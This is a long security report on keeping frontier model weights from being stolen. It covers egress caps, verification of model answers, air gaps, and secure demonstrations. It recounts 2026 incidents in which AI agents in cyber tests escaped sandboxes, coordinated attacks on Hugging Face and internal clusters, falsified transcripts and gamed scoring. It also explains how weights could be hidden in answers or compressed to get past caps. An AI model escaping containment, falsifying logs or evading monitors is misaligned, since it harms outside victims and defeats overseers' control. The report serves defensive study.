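The connected and isolated designs share one defence that doesn't depend on detecting the intruder. A leading model's weights are far larger than the answers people need from it. If a company caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, even an intruder who controls those machines can't send the weights out quickly. Ryan Greenblatt worked through the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Anthropic now uses such a cap, and the SL5 draft requires one.

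### How long a theft takes

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = size ÷ rate

Take an illustrative model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The files come to one terabyte, or eight trillion bits.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
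| 1 kilobit per second | Over 250 years |

At the fastest rate, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone investigated the first alarm. At one megabit per second, the security team would have three months to notice. At one kilobit per second, the model would be worthless long before the copy was complete.

A cap on outgoing data has to count everything that leaves, over weeks and across all connections, because attackers can split stolen files to stay under a limit on single transfers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists hacking groups and tools that do this.

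A thief could also reduce the size in the formula by compressing the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that compression of 16 to 100 times is possible. At one megabit per second, that would cut the 93 days to about six days with 16-fold compression, or less than one day with 100-fold. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest useful copy of the model, which may be far smaller than the files it stores.

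### Busy services and small groups

A cap alone can't protect a busy public model. If a service produces a million tokens a second and sends each as a two-byte number, it sends out a terabyte of legitimate answers in under six days. A cap below that rate would cut off customers, but a cap at that rate would let an intruder who took over all the traffic remove the illustrative model in the same six days. Customers would notice if every answer turned to gibberish, so a careful thief would use only part of the traffic and take longer.

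*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, calls this the main challenge for the approach. It estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a cap that allowed this output would delay theft of the weights by roughly one day. A reader suggested that the weights and one data centre's daily output are each 1 to 10 terabytes, and the author largely agreed.

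Greenblatt had been more hopeful because he compared the weights with all the text a model would produce in its lifetime. He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth. If the text could be compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would come to about a tenth of the size of the weights. An experiment with small models got below one bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical methods, and about a 60% chance that caps would at least be a useful line of defence.

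An unreleased model is much easier to protect this way. Suppose 300 researchers use the illustrative model, and the company wants a theft to take at least two years, by which time the model should be out of date. The daily allowance depends on how far a thief could compress the weights:

| Smallest useful copy | Total allowed out per day | Share for each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (no compression) | 1.4 gigabytes | 2.3 million tokens |
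| 62.5 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 86 megabytes | 140,000 tokens |
| 10 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 14 megabytes | 23,000 tokens |

Even the smallest share is about 17,000 words a day, which is plenty for someone who reads the answers but far too little for a researcher whose AI agents write code around the clock. The agents' output would have to stay behind the cap, which is why Greenblatt suggested giving heavy users machines next to the data centre. RAND's experts disagreed about whether caps would harm legitimate work, perhaps because they had different kinds of work in mind.

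### Making the answers smaller

If the company can compress its answers, it can lower the cap without giving users less. In one method, the company chooses a small model it wouldn't mind losing and runs it on both sides of the cap. The small model predicts each next word of the answer, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, so predictable words take almost no data to send.

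Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used small models tuned to particular subjects to compress chat answers to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. Asking the large model to shorten its answer before compression reduced this to about 3%. For the busy public service, the first method would stretch the six days to about two months, and the second to about six months. But a thief who compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size would more than cancel out the gain from the first method.

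Another experiment used a version of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the cap attempted a problem and sent yes-or-no questions about its attempt to a stronger model inside, which answered each with one bit. After ten answers, the small model solved between 7% and 72%, depending on the test, of the problems that it had first got wrong and a stronger model had got right. Much of the gain came from the extra time to reason. In three of the eight tests, the small model did at least as well when it answered its own questions.

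Rinberg and colleagues suggest stricter caps for more capable models, with the strongest sending only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model that writes the full text. They tested the yes-or-no method only on mathematics, science and coding problems with checkable answers. Safety researchers often need to see exactly what the strong model wrote. Lossless compression would suit them better, though small differences between the machines that compress and decompress the text can garble it.

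### The caps that exist and the one in the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data that it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. To set the limits, it also had to work out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

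By February 2026 Anthropic was describing its weights as "multi-terabyte" and said the controls made stealing them slower and easier to detect. This claim is more modest than the 2025 goal, and neither document gives the limit or the time a theft would take. According to ai.rud.is, the company still listed the controls in August, but nothing public shows whether it had tightened the limits. Because Anthropic enforces the limits in the network rather than in hardware, an intruder who controlled the right network equipment might be able to remove them.

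The hardware limit in the SL5 draft would prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. A company that ignored compression could set the limit up to 100 times too high.

Redwood Research's post describes outgoing cables that would be physically unable to carry data at a high rate. Splitters would copy the outgoing signal to several independent meters, some made by a different manufacturing process in case the usual one had been compromised. Each meter could show its count on an attached screen, with no internet connection for an attacker to use.

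### Checking that answers come from the model

Limits on outgoing data are not enough for a public service, because its legitimate traffic is large enough to hide a theft. An intruder who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in small changes to the wording of ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this.

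The method relies on the fact that a model's choice of words is only partly random. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should get almost the same answer. The check then has three steps:

1. The service logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
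2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample from the log and works out which tokens the model should have chosen.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from the expected ones.

Some differences occur without any theft, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. To avoid detection, a thief has to hide data in the choice of those tokens.

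Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much data a thief could hide in a model's answers. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 real user prompts, and counted the tokens that the checker would accept at each point in an answer. Where it would accept only one, a thief can hide nothing. For the largest model, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5% figure is an upper bound for any undetected method, so a real thief would probably hide less. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the main text.

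For the million-token service, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from six days to more than three years. If the thief could also compress the weights 100-fold, the theft would take about 12 days. So the check helps a great deal, but the company would still need to respond quickly.

The check takes less computing than generating the answer because the trusted server already has the complete text and can process all the tokens at once, while a model writing an answer has to produce them one by one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times as efficient as generating, and more for long texts. Checking a tenth of all answers would therefore add roughly 2% to 3% to the computing needed to produce them. Checking every answer before release would add 20% to 33% and some delay, but it could block a leak as well as detect it.

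These figures assume that the intruder hasn't reached the checking server, can't alter the logs and can't predict which answers the server will sample. The checking server doesn't need to be fast, so a company could keep it almost entirely air-gapped and connect it only at set times. The service itself would stay connected but could rely on this one small, isolated system.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up study, examined when to raise the alarm. It found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one unexpected token, depending on the model. An alarm that went off at the first token in the 2025 method's most serious category flagged nearly every stream of honest traffic and entirely missed one of the two kinds of simulated theft. The 2025 paper left the choice of alarm rule to each company, so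 this is a failure of one simple rule rather than of the whole approach.

Their alternative adds up weak evidence across many answers. Each suspicious mismatch raises a running score, answers without one can lower it, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The method limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, however long monitoring lasts, provided users' questions and the serving software stay similar to those used for calibration. It caught a thief who didn't know the seeds in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

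A better-informed thief could leak data more slowly and often went undetected for all 250 answers in the test. The fastest leak that usually went undetected carried less than a twentieth of a bit per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of uncompressed weights would take more than five years, even if the thief controlled all the traffic of the million-token service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates may slow weight theft enough, but that small secrets can still get out.

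Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-authored the compression study and both papers on checking answers. The acknowledgments in the 2025 paper include thanks to someone for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings". But the February list of Anthropic's notable controls for weights doesn't include the scheme, and no company has published results from using it on a leading model.

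### What a cap cannot stop

A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk or memory card. The illustrative model would fit on a one-terabyte card about the size of a fingernail. Greenblatt's proposed data centre would have a single entrance, and guards would search and scan everyone leaving. RAND's rules against carrying data out of the room have the same purpose. An insider with physical access might also connect a device that bypasses the meter, so the cables need guarding too.

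No practical cap can stop small secrets such as encryption keys, passwords, short pieces of code and descriptions of training techniques from getting out. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long, which takes about a quarter of a second to send at one kilobit per second. If that key protects a backup of the weights stored elsewhere, the thief may not need to send the weights through the cap at all, so the company has to keep such backups behind equally strict controls.

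Even a cap strict enough for a small research group allows distillation. Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if they also improve the copying model's abilities in high-risk fields, according to ai.rud.is. If each transcript were 10,000 tokens long, the set would total 200 megabytes. Sending that much data would take a few hours under the loosest cap in the 300-researcher example and about two weeks under the strictest. Anthropic also expects stronger defences against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive, so improving those defences may make a company depend more on its protections against weight theft.

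A thief also doesn't always need to remove the model. Redwood Research's post points out that an intruder could run it on the company's own machines, without the usual monitoring, and send out only the results. A plan for a cyberattack, for example, is a small file, so a cap on outgoing data can't distinguish this misuse from ordinary use. Access checks and logs have to deal with it instead.

### A test for a cap

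A company could test its cap by putting a dummy file of random data where the weights would normally be. The file should be as large as the smallest useful copy of the model. A hired team would have 30 days to get out as much of the file as it could. Random data can't be compressed, so the team would have to send every byte. The team would start with full control of the machines behind the cap, because the cap is supposed to work even after every other defense has failed.

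Under the 1.4-gigabyte daily cap in the example, total outgoing traffic in that time should not exceed about 41 gigabytes. If the team recovered more, or the independent meters' readings didn't match, data would be escaping by a route the cap doesn't cover. The test should run during normal work and include a busy period, a repair and a switch to backup equipment, since staff are most likely to loosen a limit at those times. The company should also record how many legitimate answers the cap delayed, because researchers who keep hitting it will ask for exceptions.

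The SL5 draft bases its cap on a NIST control that already requires organisations to test whether data can get out, but lets each organisation decide how often. One test would not be enough, because a later change could open a new route. In July 2026, Anthropic learned that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open in a test environment that was meant to be offline. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and a company could run a short automatic check of its cap just as often.

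## Does isolation hold against highly capable AI and state attackers?

A cap on outgoing data is useful only if data can't leave by another route. States have been finding such routes across isolated networks for almost twenty years, and in 2026 AI models found some from inside their own test environments.

### Malware that crossed air gaps

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. The malware on it, later named Agent.btz, spread to classified networks that the Pentagon kept separate from the internet. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, which could also spread on USB drives and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It had reached the offline control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

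States kept using USB drives to cross air gaps. In *Jumping the air gap* (2021), the security company ESET examined 17 sets of malicious tools that attackers had built for air-gapped networks over about 15 years, and all 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET later described a spying group called GoldenJackal, which attacked a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024 with tools that also used USB drives to reach air-gapped machines.

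The SL5 draft emphasizes blocking radio signals, but strict rules about drives would have done more against these campaigns. However, the survey could only cover discovered campaigns, and drives leave more evidence than radio signals.

AI could help attackers operate inside an isolated network without live commands. In the campaigns above, attackers could not send live commands across the gap, so their software had to carry its instructions or wait for the next drive to bring more. An AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) would need fewer instructions, and an AI company's isolated network has plenty of chips to run one. None of these campaigns used an AI agent this way.

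### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also under test. Many copies of the models ran as agents in separate sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

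The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

The sandboxes had one opening. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet for them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and also used it to leave each other messages. The main events, from OpenAI's post and its longer technical report, were these:

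- **26 May:** Agents in earlier training runs had got online through the service. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the run but advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, added new restrictions and restarted the tests.
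- **8 July:** Agents got online again through a different flaw.
- **10 to 13 July:** Agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They went on to run code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories.
- **19 July:** Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the runs.
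- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. According to OpenAI, the outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent instead went through the package service, which was an exception to the network rule.

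Accounts differ on how many other companies the agents attacked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts four unnamed services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the agents used exposed credentials to get into several outside services but attacked only one other. Another company, Modal, confirmed that the agents broke into a customer's application but not Modal's platform.

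OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for.

### METR's independent review

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload caps, to study the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

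The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They could already work out the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them too. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Trying too hard to pass a test was enough to make the agents cross the boundary, even without a desire for freedom or power.

Together, the agents did things that none had managed alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A company that tests its sandbox against a single agent could therefore overestimate how well the sandbox will hold against hundreds.

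The reviewers also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale, by making it look as though the agents had run a different command. A company therefore needs to keep its records where agents cannot reach them, even on an air-gapped network.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their review to events between 26 June and 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did and why, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's new isolation works.

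### Connections that were already open

Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs of hacking tests found three incidents with a simpler cause. In all three, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in environments from Irregular, an outside partner (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open.

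Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic contacted two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

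Anthropic first called these incidents mainly operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Its assessment became more critical after it found the fourth incident, from January. It reported that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the episode and made the danger clearer, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

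Even so, Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That conclusion is fair, but it is little evidence of how well proper isolation would have held. In later simulations that included tasks with no solution inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave the sandbox.

Other organisations had similar incidents. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). That month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic's assessment does not cover that incident, but the company plans to examine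 it.

In other cases a company had connected the model deliberately. In May, OpenAI gave some training runs controlled web access. On 13 May an agent in one of these runs used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Two weeks later, other agents with web access found six more credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack. The agents in May misused a connection they were supposed to have, so no boundary failed.

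The most recent case is harder to classify. On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a badly configured server. The model had to find and use the mistake, but it did not need a new software flaw.

| Incident in 2026 | Why the model could reach the internet | Was it a test of isolation? |
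|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | OpenAI gave some runs web access on purpose | No |
| Anthropic's four incidents | A misconfiguration at a partner left access open | No, because the environments were never isolated |
| Meta, disclosed in August | A testing company left access open | No, for the same reason |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Agents broke through flaws in a permitted service | Yes |
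| OpenAI research model, September | A server had the wrong settings | Partly, because it tested whether OpenAI could keep its settings correct |

Only the July attack shows AI breaking a boundary that people had built and believed to be closed. One case is too few to estimate how often isolation fails, but it shows that a sandbox OpenAI had tested and approved could fail against models available that summer. The mistakes matter because a company that relies on network isolation has to keep every setting right, including those at its partners, and the table suggests that companies get settings wrong more often than models break boundaries.

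### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In the first days after the discovery, OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic from the affected sandboxes, removed the package service from that environment, and locked away the research model's weights. In August, about a month before the September incident, OpenAI announced broader rules to prevent one broken service from opening a path to the internet.

OpenAI then went further, announcing in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that its most advanced models would train without live internet access. Models that need to search or browse now use a stored copy of the web. An agent can still read a page that contains somebody's password, but it can't try the password on a live site. OpenAI says the rule will last until better safeguards exist.

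If many agents share the system that serves the stored web pages, they could use it to exchange messages or attack together, as agents did with the package service. Constantin reports that OpenAI also still needs some outside links to run and monitor its tests. By this report's definitions, the new environment therefore has much stricter network isolation but no air gap.

OpenAI tested isolation with teams of its strongest models, including an upcoming cybersecurity model. It told them to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Given hundreds of billions of tokens, the agents found weaknesses in the sandboxes and in the separation between tasks. OpenAI fixed the flaws, sent corrections to the software's makers and added monitoring. It says the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models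 to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

This kind of testing now runs continuously because each software change can create a new gap and each new model is a stronger attacker than the last. Relying on models to test their own boundaries carries some risk, since a model with the goal of escaping would have a reason to hide the most useful gap it found. Adding human testers and models from another company would help reduce that risk.

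OpenAI has also tried to respond faster. In July, agents were online for 11 days before an alert led staff to stop them. In September, OpenAI seems to have paused its top training work on the day of the incident. Staff must now pause activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

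On 9 October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also now requires outside companies that test a model with its safeguards off to make the test environment's security closer to that of their own systems.

### A cheap attack on a hardened network

People can use the same abilities deliberately. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a test of two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without human help in every completed run and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, had never succeeded.

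The conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them. A real company's security team might notice the attack and cut it off. But relying on that is risky, because in July less capable agents reached OpenAI's research cluster even though the company had monitoring and staff on call.

On RAND's scale, a cybercrime syndicate has ten professionals and $1 million for one operation. If a model can do much of the professionals' work for a few hundred dollars, a small group could attempt attacks that once needed a much larger one. A leading state already has skilled hackers, so it would mainly gain speed and the ability to attack more targets at once.

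Attackers would first need a suitable model without working safeguards. They could bypass the safeguards on a public model or wait for a model with downloadable weights to catch up. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon. Attackers could also steal an unreleased model, which gives companies another reason to protect the internal versions that have no safeguards.

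The result is evidence against relying only on the security of a connected network, but the institute did not test an air gap. An attacker abroad would still have to get something across the gap first. The model could then make the internal network much easier to take over, so internal access checks would matter even more.

### Is a physical air gap the only answer left?

After AI models escaped repeatedly over the summer, many people asked why AI companies don't simply unplug their models. *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who gets this question under almost every post and thinks it shows how little most people understand about what the leading companies are dealing with.

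There is a good argument for air-gapping, because every escape and break-in in the table used a connection that physically existed. Better settings might have prevented most of them, but OpenAI had spent weeks improving its isolation when the September model found another mistake. OpenAI warns in its technical report that gaps often appear by accident, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. With no cable or wireless link to the outside, none of those mistakes could have put a model online.

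The usual reply is that isolated systems still need updates, logs and people. Each of these was part of what went wrong in July.

Updates came through the package service. On an air-gapped network, the company could keep its own copies of approved software and bring in new versions through a one-way link or on checked drives. That would remove the live connection but leave the risk of importing something malicious. Updates would also arrive later, giving anyone inside the network more time to exploit known flaws. On 19 July, agents took over a machine with the help of an operating-system flaw that had recently become public.

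OpenAI's tests need outside links partly so that staff can watch them. A one-way link could carry the logs out for staff to read, but a model might hide information in them, so the company would have to limit what they contained. Without this link, the staff would have to work inside the isolated network.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean placing research teams inside them. According to Сизов, Adler was unsure whether the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. The SL5 draft's encrypted links to remote offices would avoid some of this burden if the links are secure. Staff can also make bad decisions wherever they work, as on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could see the agents' activity and let the run continue.

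An air gap would also have prevented only half of the July incident. It would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have exchanged messages, taken control of the package service and attacked the research cluster, because all of that happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI also described a smaller case from internal use, in which a model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring its owner's other machines. It also tried to access other employees' machines but failed. Unlike an air gap, separate permissions for each user limit this kind of exploration.

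The claim that only an air gap is enough is too strong as a general rule, but it is persuasive for some work. The case for a physically separate cluster is strongest for hacking tests with the safeguards off, because these tests have no customers, can usually run against simulated targets, and are dangerous if the model gets online. For ordinary research on the same models, blocking outbound traffic, providing a stored copy of the web and monitoring constantly might be enough. OpenAI had used that combination for only a few weeks by December, so there is little evidence about how long it stays effective.

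### Tests that could settle the question

Even a small chance of escape per run matters, because companies run so many agents. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 30,000 runs gets out is about 95%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and once one agent had found a way out, it could share it with the others.

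The same arithmetic limits what a test with no escapes can prove. If a company ran 30,000 trials without an escape, it could be about 95% confident that the escape rate was below 1 in 10,000. That could still mean hundreds of escapes a year at a company that runs millions of agents. A test therefore also has to measure how quickly staff notice and stop an escape.

The fairest comparison would use two copies of the same research cluster, one with network isolation like OpenAI's and the other with no physical connection to the outside. Teams of the strongest available models would try to break out of each with the same computing budget and instructions. Both clusters would have to do normal work for several months, with software updates, repairs, outgoing logs and staff coming and going, because a short test of a newly built cluster would miss the mistakes that accumulate later.

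A second team, made up of people, would try to get in. The agreed rules would let them use AI models and approach suppliers and staff, because a state attacking an air-gapped network would do both. The testers would record each successful route, how long they took to find it and how long the defenders took to close it.

If models repeatedly escaped from the configured cluster through wrong settings or gateway flaws, and the separate cluster stopped them, the supporters of air gaps would be right about that work. If both clusters failed mainly because of imported software and employees who were persuaded to help, removing the cables would have gained little, and the money would be better spent on checking imports and vetting staff. The configured cluster might also let models out occasionally, with staff stopping them within minutes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could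 do in those minutes, so the answer could change with each new model.

Outside reviewers would need access to the boundary, which OpenAI did not include in METR's July review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says companies should need safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and the reviewers' results could go into those documents. Companies could immediately publish the number of attempts and escapes, and the detection times, but hold back the details of each flaw until it is fixed.

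## How to show or lend an unreleased model to outsiders

AI companies show unreleased models to officials, customers and journalists, and lend them to evaluators who test them for dangers. Defences against intruders do little about these people, because the companies have invited them in. The companies protect themselves mainly by deciding how much access to give each person.

### From a recording to a copy of the weights

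The table lists seven common arrangements, starting with the one in which least leaves the company.

| Arrangement | Exposure that remains | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | Information about what the model can do | Nothing, once someone has the file |
| A live demonstration run by staff | The same, plus anything else visible on the screen; a model with tools might also reach other systems | The rest of the session |
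| A supervised session in which guests type their own questions | The same, plus attempts at misuse and a small number of answers that a rival could train on | The session and each guest's login |
| A time-limited account | Use by someone who borrows or steals the login; distillation | The account, but not the answers already given |
| An evaluator's account with reduced safeguards | The same, with more harm from any misuse; the model might also break out of the evaluator's test environment | The account and any test in progress, but not damage already done |
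| Evaluators working inside the company | Techniques, plans and internal results; a disloyal evaluator has an insider's opportunities | Badges, devices and accounts, but not what the evaluators remember |
| A copy of the weights in a secure facility | All five kinds, including theft of the weights | Permission to use the copy, but the company may be unable to confirm that no other copy exists |

Evaluators who work inside the company are hard to place in this order. The model stays where it is, but they can leave knowing about techniques. RAND's experts thought this kind of knowledge could leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

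The company loses a lot of control when guests can use the model remotely. Staff supervising a session in person can see who is typing, but with a remote account they can see only whose login is in use. In April, strangers used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login.

### The parts of an isolated demonstration environment

AI companies hold demonstrations, but there is little public evidence on how they secure them. After a leak revealed Anthropic's planned retreat for European chief executives, the company described it as part of "an ongoing series of events" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Anthropic's published rules for outside testers don't cover such audiences, but a company designing a demonstration can still borrow from the controls that labs and evaluators use for testing.

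The setup for a demonstration would start with a separate endpoint that serves only that event. Staff can then shut it down without interrupting anyone else's work, and any unexpected traffic on it is easy to spot.

The demonstration should use invented data. To show the model analysing medical records, for example, the company should make up the patients and the hospital. Someone also has to check that no real organisation has the same name as an invented one, because a shared name was the problem in one of the July incidents.

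Each guest needs a credential that works only for that person, on one device, until the session ends. METR (2026) similarly protects the unreleased models that companies lend it. Its staff log in with hardware keys, most of its services accept only approved devices, and a gateway checks a token on every request to a model. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its outputs.

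The demonstration network should have no route to the internet or to the company's code, documents or other models. If all the guests are on the premises, the company can use physically separate equipment and have a real air gap. Remote guests need a connection, so for them the company can offer only network isolation. A model that uses tools should run them in a sandbox on the same closed network.

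The system should record every question, answer and action, with the person and the time, in a log that neither the guests nor the model can alter. If details later appear in the press, the company can check who saw them.

Finally, one member of staff should do nothing but watch, and should have the authority to close the endpoint immediately. Software can help. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly got online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

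### Showing a model to twenty officials

Suppose a lab wants to show twenty officials that its unreleased model can find flaws in software. It invites them to its building and registers a laptop for each of them. The day before, engineers confirm that the network is closed and have the model look for a way out. The guests leave their phones in lockers. Staff run the model on a fictional hospital's booking system for half an hour, and then the officials ask their own questions for an hour. Afterward, the credentials expire, the endpoint closes and staff wipe the laptops.

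The weights are fairly safe. If 20 officials each ask 20 questions and the answers average 500 tokens, the model sends out 200,000 tokens, or less than a megabyte of text. The lab could therefore cap outgoing data at one megabyte for the whole event without disrupting it. Even if a thief had compressed the weights to ten gigabytes, they would need 10,000 such events to get them out under that cap. Distillation isn't much of a concern either, because the officials would receive only 400 answers, while Anthropic estimates that a successful attack takes about 10,000 transcripts.

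Information about the model is much harder to contain. Officials take notes because reporting back is part of their job, and freedom-of-information laws may later let others request those notes. Visitors who leave their phones in lockers could still photograph the screen with a second phone or a camera built into their glasses. One photograph could show the model's name, an impressive answer and whatever else the presenter had open.

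Nothing in the room can stop the guests from talking afterwards. If each of the twenty officials independently had a 3% chance of telling someone they shouldn't, the chance of at least one leak would be about 46%. With five officials, it would be about 14%. The 3% is invented, but the calculation shows why the number of guests matters more than most of the equipment.

To protect confidential information, METR has new employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Everyone refers to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which model it is. METR's list of easy mistakes includes meeting titles that appear on the screens outside rooms, poor soundproofing, and betting on public prediction markets about things staff know from work. Another mistake is confirming that METR does not have access to a particular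 model, because people can then work out which models it does have.

A lab can't train twenty officials like this for one afternoon, so it should assume they will repeat what they hear. The presenters can use a codename and leave out the training methods and the release date. They can also give different groups slightly different invented details, which might help trace a leak. If even the model's existence has to stay secret, the lab should not hold the event.

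### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Evaluators need access for more than an afternoon, and they often need a version with reduced safeguards to measure a model's full abilities. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company restarted them with new rules, which it published on 31 August 2026. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

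The rules apply to organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asked each of them to commit to these practices and says it follows them too:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model's endpoint, and the keys for that endpoint stay outside the sandbox, where the model cannot take them.
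- Before every evaluation, the tester verifies that the sandbox is closed. The tester also has the model study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
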